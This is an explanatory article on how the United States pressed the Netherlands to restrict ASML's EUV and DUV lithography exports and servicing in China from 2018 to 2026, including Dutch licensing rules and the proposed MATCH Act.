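# United States pressure on the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China

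## How was China kept from buying ASML's most advanced machines in 2018 and 2019?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It is the only commercial supplier of the machines used to make the most advanced chips, and it needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to keep more and more of ASML's equipment out of China. The dispute began over one of these advanced machines, which a Chinese chipmaker ordered in the spring of 2018. The Dutch government licensed the sale, and American officials spent months lobbying against it. The licence expired in June 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine.

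### What the machines do

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer lines fit more transistors into the same area, which makes chips faster. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that only three companies can build lithography machines (ASML, and Canon and Nikon of Japan) and that lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment.

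How fine a line a lithography machine can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light. The more advanced machines using the older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV), use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The most capable of these, immersion DUV machines, project the light through a film of water, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that wavelength. They generate this light with lasers and, because ordinary lenses absorb it, steer it with large mirrors.

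A chipmaker without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips on immersion DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, made this point in January 2024 about SMIC, the Chinese company at the centre of the 2018 order. "The yield is going to kill you," he said in an interview that Fortune (2024) quoted, referring to the share of chips on a wafer that work. Wennink had an obvious interest in the subject, but US Commerce Department officials also said at the time that they had seen no evidence of SMIC making such chips at scale.

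ASML gained its monopoly on EUV after a long development. The company spent two decades and billions of dollars on research, sold its first 12 EUV machines in 2017, and hoped to sell 35 to 40 a year by 2020, according to AFP's *Dutch tech firm caught in US-China row* (2020). The monopoly also depends on suppliers that few rivals could replace. *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), from the trade site optics.org, lists high-power lasers from Trumpf and mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies. In September 2026, Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reported that ASML was still the only provider of the newest EUV machines, which cost up to $400 million each. China does have a prototype EUV machine, which engineers assembled partly from components of older ASML systems, according to a Reuters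 report relayed by TrendForce.

Washington was interested because the same fast processors go into both telephones and military systems, and are also used for artificial intelligence, 5G networks and high-performance computing. China was spending tens of billions of dollars to catch up in making them. Buying EUV machines would get it past the hardest step. Without them, it would have to develop its own or use older equipment.

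### Who decides on an export

The Netherlands makes the formal decision. According to the Dutch government's *Dutch Arms Export Policy in 2018* (2019), an exporter applies to the Central Import and Export Office, a customs office in Groningen that takes its instructions from the Foreign Ministry. The office can handle military exports to most allies itself, while the ministry decides on those to other countries. The procedure is largely the same for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, except that officials judge the application under the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation. The government has since told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that it weighs the product's properties, what a buyer could do with it, the end user and the country of destination. It can grant or refuse a permit, and it can also revise an earlier judgement.

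EUV machines need an export licence because they are covered by the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty states, not including China, agree on which military and dual-use goods to control. According to Van Gerven's *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, the list covers lithography equipment that either uses a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can produce features of 45 nanometres. EUV machines easily meet the wavelength test. The arrangement is not a treaty, and members follow it at their own discretion. However, the list is legally binding in the EU, because the Union copies Wassenaar's decisions into the annex of its Dual-Use Regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) did this for changes agreed in 2018. A Dutch company must therefore ask for permission to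 export a listed machine, but Wassenaar does not determine whether the Dutch government should grant it.

The United States has no formal role in that procedure, but under two of its own rules it claims control over goods that foreign companies make abroad.

Under the de minimis rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export rules, claims authority over a foreign-made product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (October 2015 version) define controlled content as American items that would themselves require a licence, or a formal exception from one, for the final destination, and value them at fair market price.

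Take a machine with a price of $150 million. A quarter of that is $37.5 million. Suppose it contains $45 million of American parts, or 30% of its value, but an American company could send $15 million of those parts to China without any licence. The controlled content is then $30 million, or 20%, and the machine falls outside US jurisdiction. At exactly $37.5 million it would still be outside, and at a dollar more BIS could claim it. The US control list contains the same two lithography tests as Wassenaar's, in the copy of the entry in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, so an EUV machine above the threshold would have been a listed item for the Americans too. (In October 2023 Washington cut the threshold to zero for certain DUV machines.)

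The foreign direct product rule applies to a product because of how it was made, regardless of its share of American parts. Under BIS's *Part 734*, the current regulation, a foreign-made item can come under US control if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Each version of the rule covers only certain goods and certain destinations or buyers. Washington used the rule much more in later years, but it plays no part in the published accounts of the 2018 campaign.

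### The order and the audit

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, according to Nikkei Asian Review (2019), shortly after Washington had banned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from using American technology. Reports of the order emerged within weeks, and DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018) cited reports that it was worth $120 million. At the time, Taiwan's TSMC had ordered eight EUV machines, Samsung six and Intel three. Later estimates put the price as high as $150 million, more than SMIC's profit for 2018. ASML does not identify its customers and has never confirmed that SMIC was the buyer.

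ASML said in 2018 that it would treat Chinese customers like any others and that it had permission from the Dutch and European authorities to sell them EUV machines, so the existence of the licence is not in doubt. The American government's response became public only on 6 January 2020, when Reuters published *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020). Nearly everything known about the American campaign comes from that article, and most of it comes from unnamed sources. The article gives the number of sources for most of its claims, which makes it possible to judge how well each step is supported.

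Two people said the campaign began in 2018, after the Dutch had issued the licence. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. According to two sources, the Commerce Department audited the EUV machine to see how much American content it held. One of the two said the content did not reach the 25% threshold. No government has published the audit or its figures.

A source told Nikkei Asian Review that ASML's plant in Connecticut made a fifth of the components for its machines. If that fifth is a share of value, and if all of it counted as controlled, a $150 million machine would have held $30 million of controlled content from the plant, $7.5 million below the threshold. Both are large assumptions, and the estimate leaves out parts from other American suppliers. Still, it is consistent with the reported result, and it may explain why the Commerce Department was considering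 a lower threshold for some cases by November 2019. Under the same assumptions, any threshold below 20% would have covered the machine.

### From The Hague to the White House

The United States had no legal means to stop the sale, so it tried to persuade the Dutch government to block it. Three sources told Alper and colleagues that American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Two sources said Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks, and two others said meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and in January 2019. The Americans argued that, because both countries had already agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement that this equipment had military uses, the Netherlands should take the security case seriously when deciding whether to grant a licence.

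Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands at the start of June 2019 and, according to three sources, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte in person to block the sale. The public record of the visit is consistent with their account but does not confirm it. On 3 June, Pompeo told reporters in The Hague that allies should do nothing to "endanger our shared security interest", but he did not mention chip equipment.

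When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July 2019, Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with Dutch officials, and Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology. This account rests on one former US official. The reporters could not establish whether President Trump raised the matter himself. The White House declined to comment, and Kupperman did not reply.

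By then the licence had expired. A public database of the Dutch Foreign Ministry showed that it expired unused on 30 June 2019. Alper and colleagues found no new licence in the next eight weeks, to about 25 August, which is how long the ministry normally takes over a renewal. This part of the account doesn't depend on anonymous sources, because the monthly licence reports are public (the Open State Foundation republished them as a dataset, *Overzichten wapenexport gecombineerd*). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) has since stated that its lists contain every licence issued, including those for China, so a licence's absence from them is good evidence that the ministry never granted it.

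The White House meeting cannot have caused the licence to lapse, because the licence lapsed 18 days earlier. The lapse also didn't require Dutch officials to change their minds. One of Nikkei's sources said that ASML had planned to deliver the machine at the end of 2019 and finish installing it by mid-2020. If that is right, the original licence would have expired before delivery whatever Washington did, and the sale always depended on a renewal. The decision that mattered was whether to renew the licence, which the Dutch government faced in July and August 2019, when it had just received the intelligence report.

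### What the Dutch government and ASML said

According to the Reuters investigation, the government decided shortly after Rutte's visit not to renew the licence. The government never said so. Rutte's office would not discuss an individual licence, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said only that granting licences for dual-use technology was a matter of sovereign Dutch discretion. On 17 January 2020, more than six months after the licence had expired, Sigrid Kaag, the minister for foreign trade, told reporters that the government was still "studying the risks, the security criteria and national interests" and would decide in due course, AFP reported. The Netherlands therefore stopped the sale by leaving ASML's request unanswered, without announcing a refusal.

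When Nikkei revealed the delay on 6 November 2019, one of its sources claimed that ASML was voluntarily holding the machine back to avoid upsetting the Americans. ASML denied this, telling the South China Morning Post (*Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to US pressure*) and other reporters that the Dutch government was processing a request to renew or extend its export licence and that it could not ship EUV machines to China in the meantime. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch PM, gov't to stop sale of ASML chip machine* (2020) reported that ASML gave the broadcaster NOS much the same answer in January. The statement was accurate, since ASML could not ship without a licence, but it did not explain why the government was taking so long.

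The best evidence of American pressure came from the US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra. In mid-January 2020 the Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, warned in the newspaper *Financieele Dagblad* that relations would suffer if the Dutch government gave in to the United States. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," Hoekstra replied in the same paper, calling EUV "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places", in the translation of DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). His reply publicly confirmed the pressure, though the details still depended on unnamed officials.

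There is fairly strong reason to infer that the Dutch government would have renewed the licence if the United States had not objected. In 2018 it had approved the sale of this kind of machine to a Chinese customer. A year later the machine and the destination were the same, and so, by every published account, was the customer, but the United States had spent months arguing against the sale and had supplied intelligence to support its argument. Dutch views of China may also have hardened for other reasons, and a government that changes its mind after reading new intelligence is still making its own decision. None of the accounts describes a threat of sanctions or tariffs.

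### Three mistakes in later accounts

The story has picked up errors in the retelling, and they bear on who stopped the sale.

The White House meeting took place in July 2019, but *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* dates it to July 2018, probably because the original article, from January 2020, gives the day as "July 18" without a year. The wrong date puts the meeting before the Pentagon's talks at the Dutch embassy and almost a year before the licence expired, so the link between the lobbying and the failure to renew the licence is lost.

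Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, wrongly writes that US rules imposed in 2019 stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Fortune, which published the article, had correctly reported a month earlier that the sales were blocked because the Dutch government had not issued a licence. The US Commerce Department had looked for a rule that would block the sales, but found that its own threshold did not cover the machine.

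The 25% threshold, which lets the United States block exports with enough American content, is American law, which Washington wrote and can change alone. Clarke's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography* wrongly attributes it to an agreement among the members of Wassenaar. Kaag explained the difference to parliament on 1 April 2020, after reports that the Americans might tighten their rules for chipmaking equipment. In the written exchange, Weverling, Wiersma and Kaag (2020), *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma*, she wrote that states are free to add national laws to what they agree in Wassenaar, and that individual EU members have no rule like the American one. The Netherlands had no plans to introduce one and would go on judging exports case by case, before the goods left. When two members of Rutte's party asked whether she found it acceptable for Washington to protect its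 strategic interests at the expense of Dutch companies, she declined to comment on unconfirmed reports.

### After the lapse

By March 2024, the Dutch government had still not issued an EUV licence for China, and ASML confirmed that September that EUV sales still required one. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that American officials were worried that EUV technology might have reached China anyway. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in Sjoerdsma (2026), *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, that the authorities had no grounds for enforcement action at that point, and would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence.

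The campaign of 2018 and 2019 did not target ASML's older DUV machines, and SMIC kept buying them. It ordered $1.2 billion worth of DUV equipment between March 2020 and March 2021, according to ASML (2021), about eight times the price of the EUV machine it never received.

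## How did the Netherlands come to restrict DUV machines as well?

After the EUV licence lapsed in 2019, Chinese chipmakers could still buy ASML's DUV machines. The Biden administration asked the Dutch government to stop some of those sales too. The Netherlands agreed in January 2023, and from September of that year ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newest immersion DUV machines. The Dutch list left out two older immersion models, and in October 2023 the US government claimed control over their export. The Netherlands added them to its list in September 2024 and took over the licensing.

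### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The equipment restrictions took effect the same day, according to a bureau press release, and limits on what American staff could do for Chinese chip plants followed five days later.

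Chipmakers label each generation of chips with a length in nanometres, using smaller numbers for newer chips. The rules targeted processors of 16 nanometres and below and comparably advanced memory chips. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that American toolmakers now needed a licence to sell anyone in China 11 types of machine useful only for advanced chips. Officials would presume denial if the buyer was Chinese-owned and judge case by case if it was a foreign company's plant in China. Equipment that works for both old and new chips needed a licence only if it was going to a plant that made advanced chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants therefore faced a near-ban on both kinds of equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose kind.

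ASML's DUV machines stayed largely outside these rules. American technology had no foreign substitute in the 11 types, whereas Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world lithography market in 2019. ASML also builds its machines in the Netherlands, so the normal 25% threshold for controlled American content applied to them. BIS later had to lower that threshold to zero to cover two of the DUV models, which suggests that they contained less than 25%. ASML expected the October rules to affect about 5% of its sales, according to Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls*.

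Washington imposed its own controls before its allies had agreed to anything. CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, so a delay would have let them buy more. The administration also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs that American companies were not bearing.

The risk was that Dutch and Japanese companies would move into the market the Americans had left. Developing rival machines would cost them billions, which made little sense while they had to compete with established American suppliers. A Chinese market without those suppliers might have made it worthwhile. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

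Many of the companies and groups that commented on the rules objected that Congress had said it preferred controls agreed with other countries, and that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement.

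### What each side wanted

The American request on DUV predated the October rules. In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that Washington wanted ASML to stop selling DUV machines to China. Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the Volt party, asked whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had raised this with the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, on 1 June. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2022), she answered that the conversation was confidential, but did not deny that Graves had raised it.

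CSIS infers that the United States wanted Dutch and Japanese companies not to supply substitutes for the equipment that American companies could no longer sell to China, and to stop selling China their own advanced lithography machines. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had a commercial interest in the outcome because they feared losing market share to competitors under looser rules. Dassen asked Schreinemacher whether she thought the proposed DUV ban might have economic motives. She said yes, but that the subject was too sensitive for her to say more.

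By then, the Dutch government had its own policy on chip technology. The cabinet had adopted it on 18 December 2020 and informed parliament in confidence, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022). The policy had three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of military and other unwanted uses, to avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The third aim gave the government a reason to be careful about ASML's sales as well as its technology. ASML had sold about €2 billion worth of older machines to China in 2021.

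Schreinemacher publicly accepted the American concerns but resisted moving as fast as Washington wanted. She called the concerns "justified worries". She also said the October rules had changed the playing field and that nobody could expect the Dutch to "sign on the dotted line". She wanted European countries to act together, although export control is a national power and the European Commission could not negotiate for the Netherlands. A member of parliament told the Tweede Kamer that a senior American delegation had visited The Hague and then Brussels in November. On 12 December *Financieele Dagblad* reported that the two governments had reached an agreement. When members of parliament asked about it, the minister referred them to an earlier letter and a confidential briefing (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

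### The understanding of January 2023

The talks ended in Washington on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Netherlands would keep ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion machines and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The governments planned no announcement. Rutte said the same day that if the talks produced a result, "it is questionable if this will be made very visible".

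The three governments published no text of their agreement, apparently because the Dutch and Japanese feared Chinese retaliation against their companies. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a law firm's briefing, attributes this explanation to a person familiar with the talks. It adds that, for similar reasons, each country would write its own measures instead of adopting the American rules. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open.

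Graves gave the clearest official confirmation four days later, at an event in Washington. "We can't talk about the deal right now," he said, according to a Reuters report quoted in Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions*. He suggested asking "our friends in Japan and the Netherlands". A Dutch trade ministry spokesperson had already declined to comment.

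CSIS tried to infer the deal's terms from other evidence. Its sources confirmed that the deal covered advanced lithography and included a promise not to replace American equipment, but did not say which machines counted as advanced. The Netherlands already blocked EUV, so a new agreement had to include some DUV. CSIS thought it would cover immersion DUV machines but not the older "dry" ones. In 2021, a US national commission on artificial intelligence had recommended that the three countries presumptively deny export licences for EUV and immersion DUV machines, to hold back Chinese production at 16 nanometres and below, and the October rules used the same threshold. A Chinese company, SMEE, was also marketing some types of dry DUV machine already, although they were much worse than the Dutch and Japanese ones.

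This inference was about half right. The Dutch restrictions covered immersion machines and no dry ones, but only the newer immersion models, which made the later disagreement with Washington possible.

### The Dutch regulation

On 8 March 2023 Schreinemacher announced the controls in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She wrote that the cabinet had concluded from technological developments and the geopolitical context that it needed to control more chipmaking equipment, including "the most advanced" immersion DUV machines, and that talks with "international partners" supported this conclusion. The letter does not mention China or the United States. The only foreign country it mentions is Russia, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and could block any addition to the arrangement's control list. The Netherlands would still submit a proposal there,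 but would set up a national list in the meantime.

ASML had not received a definition of "most advanced", but said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it took the phrase to mean the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. By April, Beijing had warned the Netherlands about the plan. That month, Schreinemacher (2023) reminded parliament that trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and said the government would keep explaining its reasons to the Chinese.

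The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) appeared in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It identifies machines by performance, using two measurements for immersion DUV machines, and names no models.

One criterion in the Dutch regulation is the smallest feature that a machine can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less. The Wassenaar list has the same limit but calculates the figure differently. Both multiply the wavelength of the light by a factor K and divide by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which it can focus light. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35. ASML's immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so the result is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, and Wassenaar does not require a licence. The Dutch regulation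 sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres for the same machines and brings them within the limit. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 still comes out at about 52 nanometres, so it remains outside.

The other measurement is overlay, or how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. Good overlay matters most when a chipmaker exposes the same layer several times. The Dutch limit was 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the controls applied to the NXT:2000i and later models. The Dutch government did not control ASML's less advanced DUV machines. The regulation also covered software, technology and specially designed parts for the listed machines, along with some equipment from other makers.

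The Dutch government's official explanation was that these machines help to make chips for advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and that it needed to know in advance who would use them and for what. It also cited the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies. Its legal basis was a clause in the EU's Dual-Use Regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use a different clause, on weapons of mass destruction. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said that the Netherlands had acted "on national security grounds".

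The licence requirement formally applied to all customers outside the EU, so ASML needed a licence to ship a listed machine to Taiwan as well as to China. The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. Officials would treat China differently when they decided on those applications. *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, in the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, reported that observers expected refusals for Chinese customers. It also cited a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied with the Dutch restrictions.

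### The zero threshold

The United States responded on 17 October 2023 with new BIS rules, which took effect a month later. The rules put immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less on the American control list, as the Dutch had done, and added a second group with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero for machines in the second group that were going to a plant that made advanced chips, so a single controlled American component was enough to bring them under US jurisdiction.

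BIS made one exception, giving up its claim if the country exporting the machine had the same item on its own control list. It kept the normal threshold for the more accurate machines, which the Netherlands already controlled, so the zero threshold applied only to less accurate machines that the Dutch list did not cover.

The American rules name no ASML models either. ASML later identified the machines as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which are around the middle of its range. After talks with American officials, it said the restrictions applied only to a limited number of advanced plants. Other Chinese customers could still buy both models without an American or Dutch licence.

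BIS described its controls as a step "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement". Schreinemacher had told her parliament seven months earlier that the Arrangement's members had little chance of agreeing, so the American measure was likely to stand until the Dutch changed their own list.

Dutch politicians objected mainly to the way the United States had acted. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China* cites a *Financieele Dagblad* report that the Netherlands had lost control over exports its own rules allowed. In a debate on 24 October, members of parliament asked Schreinemacher whether Washington had been right to impose the rule alone. She replied that the cabinet did not oppose it, but that "this should be tackled in a much more European way", according to Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip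 machine* (2023). She said the Netherlands had until then negotiated with the United States by itself.

### The halted shipments

The newer machines, which the Dutch did control, also caused friction. The regulation took effect in September 2023, but the government licensed some deliveries to China for the rest of that year. Bloomberg later reported in *ASML's China sales surged despite secret Dutch deal with US*, republished by AJOT, that a secret interim agreement was supposed to give priority to customers outside China until the restrictions took full effect. When demand fell elsewhere, ASML successfully lobbied the Dutch government for more licences for China. American officials had expected the agreement to limit these deliveries, but China became ASML's biggest market in 2023.

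On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for 2023 shipments of NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). ASML did not say how many it had been unable to deliver. Reuters' *ASML shares dip after Netherlands revokes licence for some China exports* (2024) reported that Beijing protested.

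The next day, Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024) reported that American officials had asked ASML directly to halt some scheduled shipments immediately, and that ASML had cancelled some of them weeks before the restrictions were due to take full effect. The report relies on unnamed sources, and ASML gave no reason for the revocation in its statement. The account is still plausible, because the licence covered only shipments in 2023 and a government acting on its own timetable could have let it expire. The zero threshold did not apply to these two models, so American officials had to rely on persuasion unless the machines exceeded the normal 25% threshold. The Dutch regulation allowed the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy.

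The Dutch government first licensed more sales than the United States wanted, then withdrew some of that permission, reportedly after American pressure. Together, the two reports suggest that the Dutch were not simply following instructions.

### The Dutch take over two models

For most of 2024, ASML faced two licensing systems for its immersion machines. It applied to The Hague for the NXT:2000i and later models, and to Washington for the NXT:1970i and 1980i if they were going to advanced Chinese plants. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published an amendment that added the two older models to its own list, effective the next day. The new entry, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), covers machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same range as the American rule.

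The exception in the American rules now applied. ASML cited it in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) and said it would seek export licenses for these machines from the Dutch government "rather than the US government". The company called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

| Immersion machines | Overlay | Dutch licence | American licence |
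|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later | 1.50 nm or less | Since 1 September 2023, for all exports outside the EU | Only above the normal content threshold |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Since 7 September 2024, for all exports outside the EU | From 17 November 2023 until the Dutch listing, for plants making advanced chips |

The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, presented the change as a Dutch security decision. "I'm making this decision for our safety," she said, adding that technological developments had made exporting these machines riskier. She had some basis for saying so, as Sterling reports in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* that SMIC and other Chinese companies had made advanced chips by exposing wafers repeatedly on such machines. But the amendment also used American wording in its passages on lithography, and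 it came a day after the US Commerce Department updated its own rules. The American measure is the more likely explanation for the exact range and the timing.

The Dutch gained the power to decide on each licence application. In return, they accepted the American view of which machines needed control. Their licence requirement is formally broader than the American one, because it applies to ordinary chip plants as well as advanced ones. The ministry expected only nine applications at first and then five a year. If the Netherlands took the two models off its list, the American exception would end and the zero threshold would apply to them again.

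## What has Washington demanded since on servicing and the remaining DUV machines?

The Dutch and American rules of 2023 and 2024 dealt mainly with new sales. Chinese chipmakers kept the machines they already had, and ASML went on maintaining them. Since April 2024 Washington has asked the Netherlands to stop some of that work, but it has not obtained a general ban. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would restrict the servicing of ASML's machines in China, end most sales of immersion DUV machines there, and apply American controls to any ally that did not adopt its own. The Dutch government calls this unacceptable. As of 7 December 2026 Congress had not voted on the final text, but a vote was due that month.

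### Why servicing matters

After delivery, a lithography machine's laser and optics degrade, its moving parts wear, and it slowly drifts out of adjustment. Because a chip's layers must align to within about 2 nanometres, even a small drift spoils chips. Chipmakers therefore need spare parts, software updates and regular calibration, much of which ASML's own engineers provide. The committee draft of the MATCH Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), defines servicing to include all of this, as well as installation, training, remote diagnosis and advice on good maintenance practice.

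If servicing ended, output at Chinese plants would probably decline gradually, as fewer chips on each wafer worked and machines dropped out when parts failed. Advanced chips would suffer first, because making them requires repeated exposures, which leave the least room for misalignment. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that tighter export rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". That estimate depends on how well Chinese engineers could repair the machines themselves. Their work on the prototype EUV machine has given them some experience with ASML's components.

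The Dutch government already had some control over servicing, because its 2023 regulation requires licences for some software and parts as well as for machines. American toolmakers faced stricter rules, since the October 2022 limits on American staff did not apply to ASML's Dutch engineers.

### The requests of 2024 and 2025

The Biden administration began pressing for limits on servicing in April 2024. Reuters reported that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, was to meet Dutch officials and ASML in the Netherlands to ask that the company stop servicing some equipment in China. In August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts when they expired at the end of the year. The prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the government would take ASML's economic interests into account. Servicing nevertheless continued, and in April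 2026 FDD Action was still calling for an end to "ongoing servicing of systems already in China".

The second Trump administration made much the same request. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that administration officials had met their Dutch and Japanese counterparts to discuss stopping ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron from sending engineers to maintain equipment in China.

From 1 April 2025 the Netherlands required licences for certain measuring and inspection equipment, but this tightening did not cover servicing or the remaining DUV machines. Klever, the trade minister, had announced it on 15 January, five days before Trump took office, so it was not a response to his administration.

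### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill six days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a narrower version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April.

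The committee text sets up two kinds of control. One applies to the whole of China and covers "key chokepoint" equipment, roughly, equipment that China cannot yet make in volume at a comparable standard. Officials would have 90 days to draw up the list. It must include everything that the United States or an ally already refuses by default to license for China, and several entries from the American control list, which bring immersion DUV machines under the control. Exporters would need a licence, which officials would refuse by default. Plants that foreign companies already own and run in China would be exempt.

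The other control applies to particular plants and covers almost any equipment, however ordinary. It applies to every Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, all Chinese makers of chip equipment, and certain companies the bill defines by reference to a 2022 law. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies those companies as SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC.

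The original House bill, which the U.S. Congress published on 2 April, also named Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and several Chinese toolmakers alongside those three. Removing Huawei's name has limited effect, because the revised bill still covers any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, whoever owns it. A Hua Hong plant that makes only older chips would escape the plant-level control, but it still could not buy a new immersion machine.

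| | Bill of 2 April | Committee version of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Servicing at restricted plants | Banned | Needs a licence |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days, plus one extension of up to 60 |

The original bill also included a nationwide ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve patterns into very cold wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped that ban but kept the nationwide ban on immersion DUV machines.

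Replacing the servicing ban with a licence requirement may be a smaller concession than it looks. The committee text requires officials to certify every year that applications to service equipment at these plants face "the same standard" as applications to export to them, and that standard is a presumption of refusal.

The bill would put pressure on allies in stages. American diplomats would start asking them for equivalent controls on the day it became law. By the deadline, officials would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted the controls, or list those that had not. The Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the exports of any country on the list. It could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the machines themselves, for instance because they contained any amount of controlled American content, or by restricting the American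 components that go into them. It would also have to write to the heads of the companies concerned, setting out the penalties.

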